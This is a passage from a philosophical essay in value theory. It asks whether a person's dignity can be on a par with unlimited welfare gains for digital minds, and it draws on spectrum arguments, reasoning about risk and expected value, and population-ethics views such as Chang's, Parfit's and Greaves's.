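The right-hand column never reaches 80 per cent. Without a common ceiling, by contrast, dignity has little support when the stakes are very high. At 10¹⁸ years, only about one ordering in 33,000, by weight, still favours refusing. It is also hard to say why the rates would have no ceiling. If doubling a permissible rate always gave another permissible rate, fifty doublings would lead from 1,000 years past 10¹⁸, but the same kind of reasoning seems to show that nobody is rich. The difficulty of finding a ceiling may only mean that the ceiling is vague.

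A permissible priority for dignity is easier to motivate. Thoughtful people have long believed that no gain in welfare could justify treating a person as a thing. If their preference for refusing such gains is fitting, then accepting never becomes better, even if the opposite preference is also fitting. However, people's having this preference doesn't show that it is fitting. The defender still has to explain what about dignity makes it fitting to refuse, however large the gain.

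### Friends who refuse to name a price

Raz's view of companionship and money might provide the explanation. In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, Chang (2001) sets out Raz's argument as it applies to friendship. If someone offers you money to end a friendship, you will probably refuse indignantly. Raz thinks that social conventions make this response part of being a friend, and that it expresses a high regard for friendship. The response must reflect some belief about how friendship and money compare. It can't be the belief that friendship is worse than money, or that the two are equally good. Nor can it be the belief that friendship is better, because then you should be happy to buy friends, and you aren't. That leaves only the belief that the two are incomparable, so Raz concludes that nobody can be a friend without believing this.

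People feel the indignation in response to direct exchanges. Many people give up a friendship by moving far away for a better-paid job, and they don't mind the suggestion that they would. Similarly, many wouldn't let someone die for any amount of money, but would spend only a limited amount to save a sailor trapped in a sunken submarine. A follower of Raz could use this distinction to explain why a government may build a hospital where somebody might be mistreated, but may not hold the woman captive in return for good years.

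Chang objects that someone who thinks her friendship is worth more than a dollar can still be a friend. Someone who had never considered whether friendship and money are comparable would not lose all her friends by giving the wrong answer. Incomparability is also symmetric, so the belief that friendship and money are incomparable favours neither and can't express a high regard for one of them. When we call a superb concert "incomparable", we mean that it is far better than the others.

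People may have another reason for neither selling nor buying friendships. They may rank avoiding a direct exchange of friendship and money first, having the friendship second and having the money third. Raz accepts that this ranking fits their choices but denies that it captures how they value friendship, since most of us don't think that a person who forgoes friendship for money acts against reason. Chang replies that such a person sometimes does make a mistake, for example if she has life's necessities but no friends, and could make friends as easily as money.

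Raz's argument is weaker still when applied to dignity. By "money" he means ordinary market goods, such as a car or a cruise. Chang points out that if a million dollars would pay for an operation to save your mother's life, its value is the value of her life. Good years of life are more like the mother's life than like the cruise. People are also willing to give up welfare to protect someone's dignity. For instance, they pay taxes to free captives, and nobody finds that insulting. Raz ruled out the belief that friendship is better than money on the grounds that people refuse to trade either one for the other, but people do not refuse both trades between dignity and welfare.

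Raz also says that someone who cares more about money than friends makes no mistake and does no wrong, but is incapable of having friends. Few people would judge someone who holds a woman captive so mildly. A follower of Raz could answer that respect for persons, unlike friendship, is a practice that nobody may opt out of, but would then have to defend that claim without relying on social conventions.

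### Owing it to someone not to compare

Even if a decent agent must refuse to weigh the woman against the good years, the two may still be comparable in value. In her 1997 introduction, Chang distinguishes between the judgement a person owes her friends when she has to choose and the truth about how friendship and money compare. Similarly, a teacher may owe it to her pupils not to rank them by talent, even if one is more talented than the rest.

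The model of permissible orderings suggests the reply that if "better" just means "what we ought to prefer", and no preference between Refuse and Accept(n) is fitting, then neither option can be better. The teacher's case shows the weakness of this reply, because her duty comes from her role and not from her pupils' talent. The reply is more plausible for dignity than for talent, though, because dignity *is* a standing that other people must respect, which makes the duty hard to separate from the value.

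Elizabeth Anderson's view avoids the difficulty in another way. She thinks a thing's value consists in the attitudes it is rational to have towards it, and that intrinsically valuable things generally have "a status, not a weight". If you could save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship, you would ask what you owe each person, not which of the two is worth more. Chang answers that a comparison doesn't need weights, since a friendship is better than a stick of bubble gum even though no unit measures both.

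Neither Raz nor Anderson really supports parity. If comparing the woman's dignity with welfare is unfitting in itself, it is equally unfitting whether the welfare is one good day or a billion years. Every permissible ordering then has a gap whatever the size of the gain, so refusing is not better even when the gain is a single day. Anderson recommends that the agent ask what she owes each party. On that approach, the agent owes the woman her freedom and presumably owes nothing to digital minds that will never exist, which is a reason to think that refusing is right rather than that either choice is acceptable.

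### Priceless or not priceable

Chang observes that "friendship has no price" can mean either that friendship is priceless, and so worth far more than money, or that it is not priceable, because it cannot be compared with money in value. The two readings of Kant differ in the same way. If dignity is priceless, refusing is better for every n, and if it is not priceable, neither option is better.

The claim that dignity has no equivalent does not by itself rule out an upper limit. If the permissible rates run from 1,000 to 1,000,000 years, dignity has no equivalent, but a large enough welfare gain still outweighs it. To rule this out, the defender also needs Kant's claim that dignity is *above* all price, which more naturally supports the view that dignity outweighs any welfare gain.

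Kant's view also counts against explaining unlimited parity by saying that the rates at which people trade dignity for welfare have no common upper limit. On that explanation, everyone must be willing to trade a person's dignity for some amount of welfare, and people differ only in how much they demand. A Kantian will hardly be satisfied that there is no upper limit on what people may demand. If giving priority to dignity is permissible, her refusal to trade is at least fitting, though she has to accept that other people's willingness to trade may be fitting too.

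### Trumping and discontinuity

Trumping, Griffin's name for lexical priority, doesn't require this concession. Neither does his weaker relation of discontinuity, on which a large enough amount of one good outranks any amount of another. Griffin also counts it as discontinuity if, once we have enough of one good, any amount of another outranks any further amount of the first. Someone might say, for example, that once a world contains plenty of good lives, any amount of dignity outranks any further gain in welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Griffin called both relations kinds of incommensurability, although both are compatible with exact measurement of the two values.

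Both relations are stronger than parity because they rank dignity above welfare, though discontinuity does so only if the wrong to the woman is grave enough. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that Griffin's relations leave "no ambiguity" about which value outranks the other. Parity with no upper limit implies only that accepting never becomes better. It therefore can't establish that the agent should refuse, but it also doesn't imply that someone who accepts for the sake of a billion good years has chosen the worse option.

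Jensen (2007) argues in *Superiority in Value and the Repugnant Conclusion* that where value is additive, the weaker form of superiority implies the stronger. Suppose that sparing the woman a thousand hours of captivity outranks any number of good years, and that each hour counts equally. Sparing her all thousand hours then outranks 1,000 × n years, for every n. Dividing both sides by a thousand shows that sparing her a single hour outranks n years, for every n. A believer in discontinuity who thinks a billion good years outweigh one hour of captivity but not years of it must therefore deny that the hours simply add up.

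The same calculation applies to parity with no upper limit. If no number of good years is better than sparing her a thousand equally bad hours, then no number is better than sparing her one such hour. So a defender of this kind of parity also needs to say that prolonged captivity is worse than the sum of its hours, perhaps because it takes away a person's control over her life.

Chang proposes a relation close to discontinuity that holds between particular goods rather than whole kinds of goods. One good is "emphatically better" than a second if it is better than the second and than anything of the second's kind that is at least as good as the second. Her close friendship with Eve may be emphatically better than a million dollars. Her strained acquaintance with the local butcher is also a friendship, but she thinks it is clearly not better than a million dollars' worth of market goods. Similarly,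 refusing may be emphatically better than Accept(10,000) even though a large gain could outweigh a petty slight.

Chang thinks Raz and Anderson have mistaken emphatic betterness for incomparability. Defenders of unlimited parity may have made a similar mistake. Someone who feels that no number of good years could make up for the woman's captivity probably thinks that refusing is better, rather than that either choice is acceptable. To support their view, defenders need people who are certain that accepting never becomes better but uncertain that refusing stays better. Such people exist, since someone can be sure that a wrong is too grave for any gain to outweigh and still hesitate to say that an agent who saves a civilization chose the worse option.

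### Torment for billions

People who hesitate may come to disagree when the welfare at stake is relief from suffering. Suppose experimenting on the woman were the only way to cure a disease that would otherwise leave billions of people in agony for life. Many people would say it is better to experiment on her, however terrible that is.

A defender can reply that parity already permits the experiments. Carrying them out wouldn't be choosing a worse option, and to many people the size of the stakes seems to require no more than that. The defender denies only that the experiments are better than leaving the woman alone. If priority for dignity is permissible but has little weight, the defender can add that the experiments are almost better. This reply won't satisfy someone who is sure that refusing would be a moral disaster.

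The defender could instead accept that relieving the agony is better than refusing, but deny that creating good years ever is. The running example concerns good years that nobody would otherwise live, and many people think it matters more to relieve misery than to create happy lives. But if some number m of good years were better than relieving the agony, Accept(m) would also be better than refusing, because "better than" is transitive. The defender must therefore say that no number of good years is better than relieving billions of people from agony. Some people believe this anyway, but it is a substantial claim about happiness and suffering that has nothing to do with dignity.

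### Parity, incomparability or rough equality

If no improvement makes accepting better, one might suspect that the options are incomparable. The clear verdict about one good day doesn't rule this out, because the options may be incomparable only when the gain is larger.

A better test is whether the number of years still matters once accepting is no longer worse. On Chang's account of parity, the differences between options can themselves be ranked, so Mozart may differ less in creativity from Michelangelo than from Talentlessi. In the table above, a billion years have more support than a million, though not enough to make accepting better. If the agent thinks that a billion years give her a stronger reason to accept than 10,000 do, she is still comparing the options in some way. If she thinks that, after the first few thousand, additional years make no difference to how accepting compares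 with refusing, her view differs little from incomparability.

Under Rabinowicz's definition, both structures in the table are cases of parity, but the gaps that Raz's argument suggests would make the options incomparable. It is less clear whether Chang would call the two structures parity. It is hard to place both 10,000 years and 10¹⁸ years in the neighbourhood of one person's dignity, though her account allows exceptions.

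"Rough equality" is the wrong name for either structure. Boot does not apply the term to Parfit's example of the two thousand strangers, because a large improvement leaves that comparison unsettled. In both structures, likewise, no improvement to Accept(n), however large, settles the comparison in its favour.

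## What parity with no upper limit costs

If no number of good years can make the woman's captivity the better option, then there is also some much smaller difference between two wrongs that no number of good years can make up for. This follows from a spectrum argument, in which many small trades, each apparently acceptable, lead to a conclusion that most people reject.

### From a passing slight to enslavement

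Imagine 101 ways of treating the woman, in order of how gravely they violate her dignity. The mildest is a passing slight, such as a dismissive remark. Later in the series somebody locks her in a room for a minute, then for two minutes, then for an hour. The gravest is what happens to her in Accept(n), which amounts to enslavement. Each treatment is only slightly worse than the one before it. Now combine each treatment with some number of good digital years, so that there are 101 options. The argument runs:

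1. For some number of good years, the slight together with those years is better than Refuse.
2. However many good years accompany one treatment, some larger number would make the next treatment, together with those years, the better option.
3. "Better than" is transitive.
4. So for some n, Accept(n) is better than Refuse.

Few people would reject the first premise, and the second is plausible at almost any step. If the agent is going to lock the woman up for an hour to gain a million good years, and keeping her there one more minute would gain a trillion, the extra minute seems worth it.

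Anyone who thinks that parity has no upper limit must reject the second premise or one of the others. Suppose she rejects the second at the step from an hour to an hour and a minute. Then for some number of good years, perhaps a million, an hour in the room with those years is not worse than an hour and a minute with any number of years, even 10¹⁸.

Chang's doubt about drawing such a line between middle-class and upper-middle-class lives also applies here, because confinement for an hour and confinement for an hour and a minute are neighbouring levels of the same wrong.

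The exchange-rate model gives the same result by addition. The years someone demands for the whole captivity equal the years she demands for the slight plus those she demands for each of the hundred steps after it. If no one could permissibly demand more than a million years for the slight or for any one step, no one could permissibly demand more than 101 million for the captivity. So if the permissible rates for captivity have no common upper limit, the permissible rates for the slight or for at least one of the steps have no common upper limit either.

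### One break or two

The number of breaks the chain needs depends on how its two ends compare. Handfield (2014), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, discusses a spectrum of pains that runs from a month of excruciating torture, through food poisoning, flu and migraine, to many years of a mosquito bite. Each pain is a little milder than the one before but lasts much longer, so it seems worse. Yet the mosquito bite seems better than the torture. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels took such examples as a reason to doubt that "better than" is transitive.

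Handfield keeps transitivity and denies that every step makes things worse. He imagines someone who has clear preferences about most neighbouring pairs but hesitates over two. For instance, if this person has either flu or a longer migraine, he won't swap it for the other, even if the experimenters offer him a small bonus.

One break in the chain of improvements would not be enough. Suppose someone gives dignity lexical priority, so that Refuse is better than Accept(n). She thinks that every step in the chain of treatments is an improvement except the one from option 40 to option 41, which are on a par. Option 41 is then worse than Accept(n), because only improvements lie between them. Accept(n) is worse than Refuse, and Refuse is worse than option 40. By transitivity, option 41 is worse than option 40, so the two are not on a par. A second break, say between options 70 and 71, blocks this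 argument, because option 41 need no longer be worse than Accept(n).

The reasoning also fails if Accept(n) is only on a par with Refuse. Parity with no upper limit therefore requires just one break, at which neighbouring options are on a par. The view that refusing is always better requires either two such breaks or one step at which the slightly graver treatment is worse however large the gain.

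Giving up transitivity would avoid breaks, but Handfield thinks this is much worse. An agent whose judgements form a cycle might pay a little for each apparent improvement and end up where she started. When she compares all the options at once, she finds each worse than some other, so she may as well choose the torture.

He prefers to doubt the premise about the steps because it involves a long series of value judgements, whereas the judgement about torture and the mosquito bite compares only two very different things. This is a good reason in his case because he keeps the periods of time modest, since he doubts that we can reliably weigh torture against millions of years of mild discomfort. A defender of unlimited parity can't be so cautious, because her view covers every n. She has to trust a judgement about 10¹⁸ years over a judgement about one more minute in a locked room.

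### Radical incommensurability

Parfit's continuum argument in population ethics has the same form. It begins with a fairly large population of people with excellent lives. In the next population everybody's life is slightly worse, but there are many more people, and this seems better on the whole. After enough steps we reach an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. By transitivity this last population is better than the first, a result Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Each step relies on the premise that enough extra people can always make up for a slight loss in the quality of life, which Arrhenius and Stefánsson call "Quantity".

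Parfit answered that neighbouring populations may be only imprecisely equal. At one point he suggested that no gain in numbers could outweigh even a slight loss of quality. Hájek and Rabinowicz object that this claim is far stronger than he needs. It would imply that taking one second of pleasure from each excellent life while adding millions of people is not an improvement. A defender of dignity has the same reason to allow only a few breaks. If every step were a break, no gain in welfare could make up for adding one rude word to a rude remark.

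A single break stops the chain only if the parity persists however many good years we add. Suppose that an hour of confinement with a million good years is on a par with an hour and a minute of confinement with two million, but that the longer confinement would be better with a billion. The chain can then continue with a billion years instead of two million.

In *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018) argue that such replies need "radical" incommensurability, which they consider a significant drawback that others had overlooked. Their claim concerns the usual form of the argument, in which no amount of the mildest pain is as bad as the torture. They argue that explaining the break by vagueness has a similar drawback, because the indeterminacy must also be radical.

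The defender of unlimited parity already believes that no welfare gain can end the incommensurability between Refuse and Accept(n). But the difference between freedom and enslavement is enormous, which may seem to explain why welfare can't make up for it. Because of the chain, she must say the same about two treatments that are nearly alike. Thornley's *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* presents a similar choice. Lexical views about populations imply either that some good life is better than any number of slightly worse lives, or that the relation "at least as good as" is radically incomplete. Thornley notes that one might prefer the Repugnant Conclusion to both. Someone who reacts similarly to the dignity chain should accept that parity has an upper limit.

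She could try to show that some small step makes a large difference. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that a person who gradually loses contact with others may at some point become unable to flourish, so that a slight further loss deprives her of something precious. Kant's rule against using people merely as means might mark a similar point in the woman's treatment, but that point comes too early. A borrower who lies to get ten pounds also uses the lender merely as a means, and few people deny that some number of good lives would be better than avoiding that lie. If the crucial point comes later, when the use becomes grave enough, it again depends on degrees of gravity, and it is hard to see what one more minute could change.

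People may place the point differently, and each person's point may be vague. Christopher Knapp and Mozaffar Qizilbash gave this kind of answer about pain. They held that "awful" is vague and that pains in the middle of the spectrum are borderline cases. On such a view, there need not be a particular minute that definitely makes the difference. Handfield doubts that this is enough, because one pain can be definitely worse than another even when both are borderline cases of "awful".

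### Chang's parity solution

Chang, in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that parity stops such chains more successfully than incommensurability, incomparability, indeterminacy or Parfit's imprecision, which she thinks either fail to solve some of the puzzles or bring grave difficulties. The chains all assume what she calls Uniformity, that no qualitative difference between neighbours affects how they compare. She rejects this and holds that there is a qualitative shift somewhere along the chain, after which items are on a par with their immediate predecessors instead of better. She thinks a single break would be implausible in a finely graded series, so she expects a zone of such items, though we may not know where it begins or ends.

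Chang limits her solution to chains that meet three conditions. Two factors must be able to favour different options, each step must slightly reduce one factor while greatly increasing the other, and a very unbalanced mixture of the two must not be better than a more balanced one. Respect for the woman and the number of good years meet the first condition, and the steps meet the second. But the third requires that Accept(n) is not better than Refuse even when n is vast, which is the judgement in dispute. So people who already make that judgement can use Chang's solution to keep it, but the solution gives no one else a reason to make it.

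A defender of dignity also cannot easily avoid the chain by saying that dignity concerns duties and not the value of outcomes. Chang thinks such arguments may apply to duties too, because one duty can be more significant than another even if nobody can add duties up. The duty not to lock someone up for an hour and a minute is presumably only slightly more significant than the duty not to lock someone up for an hour.

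Parity is easier to accept than incomparability in one respect, since it doesn't imply that an extra minute makes two otherwise similar options impossible to compare. But it still has to hold as the number of years grows, and an hour and a minute in the room with 10¹⁸ good years is hardly in the same neighbourhood of value as an hour with a million. Spreading the parity over a zone makes it less arbitrary where the break starts, but it also adds steps at which the next option isn't better.

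### Why each step looks like an improvement

It is odd that nearly all of the steps look like improvements if some of them are not, because people usually feel torn between options that are on a par. Hájek and Rabinowicz answer that the options at the break are "almost better" than the ones before them, and people mistake this for being better.

Their construction is easy to adapt to dignity. With a hundred steps, it uses a hundred permissible orderings, each with its crucial point at a different step. Each ordering ranks every option beyond its crucial point below every option before it. At all other steps, the ordering favours the next option if enough years come with it. Ninety-nine of the hundred orderings then favour each step, yet all hundred rank the slight above the captivity. With a thousand steps and a thousand orderings, 99.9 per cent favour each step.

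Those orderings make captivity worse than the slight, and so represent a strict view of dignity. We can represent parity by giving them a fifth of the total weight and letting the other orderings trade dignity for welfare at every step. If the gains are large enough, about 99.8 per cent of the orderings now rank each step as an improvement, while at most 80 per cent rank Accept(n) above Refuse. The small share that ranks each step as worse adds up to a substantial share over the whole chain.

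If the rates for captivity merely lack a common upper limit, no one's ordering has to contain a crucial point. The break appears only when we consider all the orderings together. This is less mysterious than a sharp point in one person's preferences, but it still requires that people may reasonably demand any number of years, however large, in exchange for one small worsening.

Arrhenius and Stefánsson ask what we should do when one option is almost better than another. If every permissible ordering except one favours an option, it does not seem implausible that we ought to choose it. One could then restate the whole chain with "more choiceworthy" in place of "better". This worry does apply to dignity, since someone who defends dignity wants to know how to act. She can reply that near-unanimity is an unreliable guide in a chain. In the example of the hundred orderings, nearly all the orderings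 favour each step from the slight to the captivity, but all of them favour going back to the slight.

Their main objection doesn't apply to the chain about dignity. They argue that to resist a related argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, Hájek and Rabinowicz would have to allow an implausible amount of weight on equality, and so accept that one population can fail to be worse than another of the same size in which everyone is better off. But no step in the dignity chain makes everyone better off, because every step makes the woman worse off.

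An agent who meets the steps one at a time, and is willing to exchange options that are on a par, can go all the way from the slight to the captivity without ever choosing something worse than what she has. Handfield describes a rule, which the economist Michael Mandler studied, that would prevent this by requiring the agent to give up what she has only for something strictly better. An agent who follows the rule stops at the first break. However, the rule protects the woman only because the agent starts with the slight. If the woman is already captive and a billion good years depend on keeping her there, releasing her is only on a par with continuing, so an agent who follows the rule keeps her captive.

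### How parity spreads to every risk

Someone might deny that the treatments form a smooth series, because being a slave may be so unlike being insulted that every path between them contains a jump. Arrhenius and Stefánsson consider a similar claim about levels of welfare. They reply that lotteries can fill such gaps, since a small change in probabilities changes a lottery's value only slightly.

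Their reply works for dignity too. There are options between Refuse and Accept(n) with a 1 per cent chance of the woman's captivity, a 2 per cent chance, and so on. If enough good years could make up for each added percentage point, some number of good years would make certain captivity better than refusing. A defender of unlimited parity must therefore say that there is some slight increase in risk that no gain in welfare can outweigh.

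On the standard way of ranking risky options, this is true of *every* increase in risk. The standard method multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results to get an expected value. Suppose a policy is certain to yield n good years, all of which count equally, and adds a probability p that somebody suffers a violation like the woman's. For a person whose exchange rate is *w*, the expected loss is p × *w*. She therefore prefers the policy only if n is greater than p × *w*, which means that her rate must be below n/p. If the permissible rates have no upper bound, then:

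For every p above zero and every n, some permissible *w* makes p × *w* greater than n.

So no gain in welfare makes a policy better if the policy adds any risk to dignity. Suppose a medicine would give ten million people one more good year each, but making it adds a one-in-a-billion chance that someone in the supply chain will enslave a worker. Anyone whose rate is above 10¹⁶ years would prefer not to make the medicine, so making it is not better. If the highest permissible rate were a million years, the expected loss would be at most a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours, and the medicine would easily be worth making.

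Making the medicine isn't worse either, so parity is less damaging here than lexical priority, which would forbid making it. But a health minister who refused to make it because of that one-in-a-billion chance would not be choosing anything worse, which is hard to accept. Almost any two large policies differ at least slightly in the chance that someone will enslave someone else, so neither is better unless the one with more welfare also carries no more of that risk. Andersson and Herlitz point out that when options are incommensurable, a theory on which we should bring about the most good, or do what we have most reason to do, gives no guidance. Such theories would then give very little guidance on public policy.

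The problem is less serious if we look at degrees of support and the exchange rates merely lack a common ceiling. With the weights from the earlier examples, a policy that gains a billion years at a one-in-a-billion risk of a violation has as much support as a certain violation that gains 10¹⁸ years, about 99.997 per cent. But if orderings with a fifth of the weight give dignity lexical priority, the opposition never falls below a fifth, however small the risk. Permissible priority for dignity seemed easier to motivate than exchange rates with no common ceiling, but it is much harder to accept when we consider risk.

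### Ignoring small risks or giving up expected value

The obvious reply is to treat very small risks, say those below one in a million, as zero, which would make the medicine better. But small risks add up. If a government adopts a million policies, each with an independent risk just below the cut-off, the chance of at least one violation is about 63 per cent. Each policy passes on its own, but a single decision about the whole programme would have to count the risk. The cut-off also creates a new break, because no gain in welfare can make up for raising a risk from just below one in a million to just above it.

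Another reply is to reject expected value and compare policies circumstance by circumstance. In nearly every circumstance, the medicine brings ten million good years and nobody enslaves anyone. In the rare remaining case, the result resembles Accept(10,000,000), which the defender considers on a par with Refuse. The medicine thus does better in almost all circumstances and worse in none, and any option like that may seem better overall.

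This rule gives absurd results when combined with unlimited parity, as a coin toss shows. Suppose that Refuse is on a par with both Accept(10,000) and Accept(10¹⁸), and compare three options:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | Accept(10¹⁸) | Refuse |
| Y | Refuse | Refuse, plus one good year |
| Z | Accept(10,000) | Refuse, plus two good years |

Y is better than X by the rule, because Y is on a par with X if the coin lands heads and better if it lands tails. Z is better than Y for the same reason, so by transitivity Z is better than X. But choosing Z over X means giving up nearly 10¹⁸ good years on heads to gain two on tails, and since X and Z carry the same risk to the woman, even someone who gives dignity lexical priority would prefer X.

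A puzzle by Caspar Hare suggests that comparing circumstance by circumstance can also miss real improvements. In a version for dignity, a fair coin decides which of two buttons leads to Refuse and which to Accept(10,000). The left button also adds one good year to whichever result it leads to. However the coin lands, the left button's result is not better than the right button's, since one year is too little to make it better. Yet both buttons offer the same chances of Refuse and Accept(10,000), and the left button adds a year. On Rabinowicz's model, every permissible exchange rate favours the left button by exactly one year of expected value, so pressing it is better, but an agent who only compares the results in each circumstance has no reason to prefer it.

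Other departures from expected value may avoid these problems, but they can't avoid the chain of percentage points, which relies only on transitivity. At most, they can confine the break in the chain to certain levels of risk, such as those close to certainty. A defender who does this has to explain why a 99 per cent chance of enslaving someone can be traded against welfare when a 100 per cent chance can't.

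Her view is more defensible if it covers only violations that the agent commits on purpose. Whoever makes the medicine doesn't enslave anybody, and Nozick's constraint likewise applies only to what an agent does. This restriction avoids most of the problems with public policy, but an agent may still be unsure whether her own act is a violation. In any large trial of a dangerous drug, there is some chance that somebody forced a participant to sign the consent form. If unlimited parity covers that case, no medical benefit makes running the trial better than cancelling it. If it covers only agents who know that consent is missing, a researcher can avoid it by not asking whether participants were forced to sign.

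## Limits on the value of welfare and on adding it up

If there is a highest permissible exchange rate between dignity and welfare, a valuable medicine can be worth making despite a one-in-a-billion risk of enslavement, but parity ends once a welfare gain is valuable enough. Parity can still hold if enormous welfare gains are not enormously valuable. Each further year of welfare might add less value than the one before, so that the total levels off. Or the gains of separate minds might not add up to one large claim against the woman.

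### A curve that levels off

Suppose the value of n good years is

v(n) = 500,000 × n / (n + 1,000,000),

in the same units as the permissible rates, which run from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The first year is worth about half a unit, and a million years are worth 250,000. The value reaches 1,000 at about n = 2,004, where accepting stops being worse than refusing and the two are on a par. Accepting never becomes better, because v(n) stays below 500,000, which is half the highest permissible rate. With the weight spread evenly over the rates on a logarithmic scale, the share of orderings that favour accepting approaches 90 per cent and never passes it.

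The verdict changes if the same curve has a different ceiling.

| Ceiling on v(n) | Parity begins at about | Accepting is better beyond |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | Never (refusing is always better) | Never |
| 500,000 | 2,004 years | Never |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 years | 1 billion years |
| 2,000,000 | 500 years | 1 million years |

If the total value of welfare has a ceiling below the lowest rate, refusing is better for every n, although a large gain could still outweigh a petty slight, for which the rates are lower. If the ceiling is even a tenth of one per cent above the highest rate, a large enough gain ends parity. Parity can also end when each year adds less value than the one before. If n years were worth the square root of n, for example, accepting would be better beyond a trillion years.

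The curve with a ceiling of 500,000 units gives a sensible result for the medicine, since ten million good years are worth about 455,000 units and the expected loss is at most a thousandth of a unit. But the curve also implies a strange degree of caution about large gains. A guaranteed billion good years are worth slightly more than 499,500 units, while a 99.9 per cent chance of any larger number, with nothing otherwise, is worth less than 499,500. An agent should therefore take the guaranteed billion over a 99.9 per cent chance of 10¹⁸ years, even when nobody's dignity is at stake.

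A ceiling on the value of welfare also interrupts the chain of small steps from a slight to enslavement, without making any one minute of confinement special. Once an option includes a billion good years, further years can add only about 500 units, so they can't justify a step that requires more than that to offset it. After a trillion years, all further years together can add only half a unit, which is what a single year was worth at the start. If everyone may demand more than half a unit for even a petty slight, an agent who had secured a trillion good years could never justify one by a further gain.

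### Fewer people, more value

Philosophers developed curves like this to value populations. Hurka's *Value and population size* (1983) defends the common view that extra people add more value when there are few people than when there are many. Sider's *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* (1991) describes Hurka's comparison with endangered species, whose members we work hard to save because so few are left.

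Greaves gives a formula for such views in *Population axiology*, where a world's value is its average welfare multiplied by a function of population size that rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling. An extra good life adds nearly its full value to a small population, but the ranking of large populations depends almost entirely on their average welfare. No number of lives barely worth living can therefore be better than a large population of excellent ones. Ng (1989) discusses a similar "number-dampened" total in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, though he favours the ordinary total for impartial comparisons. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) compares an upper limit of this kind to the sum of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, which never rises above one.

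These views limit the value of increasing the population, which is not quite what a defender of parity needs. Suppose the population stays the same and one digital mind's good life keeps getting longer. Each added year raises average welfare, so on Greaves's formula the value of the world grows without limit. For v(n) to level off regardless of who lives the years, the ceiling has to apply to welfare itself.

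It is hard to see why additional welfare should add less and less value. On the curve with a ceiling of 500,000, the 999 billion years between the first billion and the first trillion add about 499 units. The first 999 years add about the same, though the later years are just as good for those who live them. Greaves distinguishes how good a life is for the person living it from how much it adds to the value of the world, and a defender of the ceiling can say that only the second declines. This is hard to believe unless the later lives merely repeat the earlier ones.

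The defender also has to deny that dignity levels off in the same way, since otherwise a thousandth captive might hardly count. If every violation counts in full, 500 violations make refusing better for every n. The defender will welcome that result, but she needs to explain why dignity adds up across persons when good lives do not.

### Egyptians and distant planets

Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, distinguish additive theories, on which a world's value is the sum of what each being contributes, from non-additive ones. A theory that puts a ceiling on total welfare is non-additive, and it makes the value of an extra good year depend on how many good years there are elsewhere.

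James Hudson raised this dependence as an objection to Hurka in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*. In Sider's version, someone creates a hermit who has a good life and never affects anyone. The hermit lowers average welfare if very many ancient Egyptians lived much better lives than his, and raises it if they lived terribly. A view that ranks worlds by average welfare therefore makes the rightness of creating him depend on the Egyptians, which seems absurd. Sider agrees that Hurka's theory has the same defect.

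If the ceiling covers all welfare, the verdict on the woman's captivity also depends on the Egyptians' welfare. If the world already contains a billion good years, n more good years can add at most about 500 units. That is below the lowest permissible rate, so refusing is better for every n and there is no parity. The roughly eight billion people alive today together live a billion years in less than seven weeks. If even a modest share of human life has been good, humanity passed a billion good years long ago.

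A gentler curve restores parity, but a large enough welfare gain then ends it. Suppose a trillion good years already exist, and we stretch the curve so that it reaches half its ceiling there, while the very first year is still worth half a unit. The ceiling is then 500 billion units. A further year is worth an eighth of a unit, and accepting becomes better at about eight million years. *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* similarly concludes that, given plausible facts about the size and welfare of the world's population over time, two views on which extra lives have diminishing value are close to simply adding up welfare. A curve could still protect the woman if it happened to flatten just after the present, but there is no obvious reason for it to do so.

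She might instead apply the ceiling only to the years that depend on the choice. The result then depends on how we divide up the gain. Suppose the captivity leads to a thousand discoveries, each of which produces a million good years. Taken together, the billion years are worth about 499,500 units, and accepting is on a par with refusing. Valued separately, each discovery is worth 250,000 units, and the total of 250 million makes accepting far better.

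A further problem with Hurka's theory is that adding good lives that are below average can make a world worse. Greaves shows that, under this theory, adding some miserable people can even be better than adding a larger number of people with good lives. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* extends this result to many other views that avoid Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, given a mild assumption about how they behave in the limit.

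Sider constructs but does not endorse Geometrism, a theory on which every good life improves the world. It ranks the people with good lives from best off to worst off, counts the first person's welfare in full, and divides each later person's welfare by a successively higher power of a number slightly above 1. If that number is 1.001, any number of equally good lives together are worth less than 1,001 of them counted in full. But one super-beneficiary's welfare can still add value without limit, because the best-off person always counts in full. The theory also implies that moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one can make things worse.

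### Why suffering should not level off

If bad years followed the same curve as good ones, and a billion years of agony already existed, adding 999 billion more would be hardly worse than adding 999. Geometrism has a similar consequence, because with the same numbers, no number of equally miserable lives could be as bad as 1,001 such lives counted in full. Parfit considers this indefensible because additional suffering never becomes less bad. Also, if the badness of suffering had a ceiling no higher than the highest permissible rate, curing billions of people of lifelong agony could never be better than leaving the woman alone.

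The natural reply is that only the value of good things levels off as they are added up. Relief from enough agony could then outweigh the woman's dignity, while no number of new good years could. The defender wanted both results in the case where the experiments were expected to produce a cure.

But the reply has strange results when a civilization has both good and bad years. Suppose that one digital year in a million is so miserable that it subtracts one unit of value, and that this amount never declines. A civilization with a billion good years then has a thousand miserable ones and is worth about 498,500 units. At 500 billion good years the misery cancels all the good, and at a trillion the civilization is worth about minus 500,000 units, even though it has grown only by adding communities just like those it began with. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, call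 this kind of result "Another Absurd Conclusion". They point out that life on Earth might be good, but similar life on many other planets might make the universe bad.

Their name for it alludes to an earlier case of Parfit's, in which the ceiling applies separately to each period of time. In his example, one person in every ten billion has a life not worth living and nearly all the others live very well. The outcome is very bad if an enormous number of these people live in a single century, but very good if the same number live over ten billion centuries. Such a ceiling would make it worse to run digital minds fast than slowly, even if they lived the same lives at either speed.

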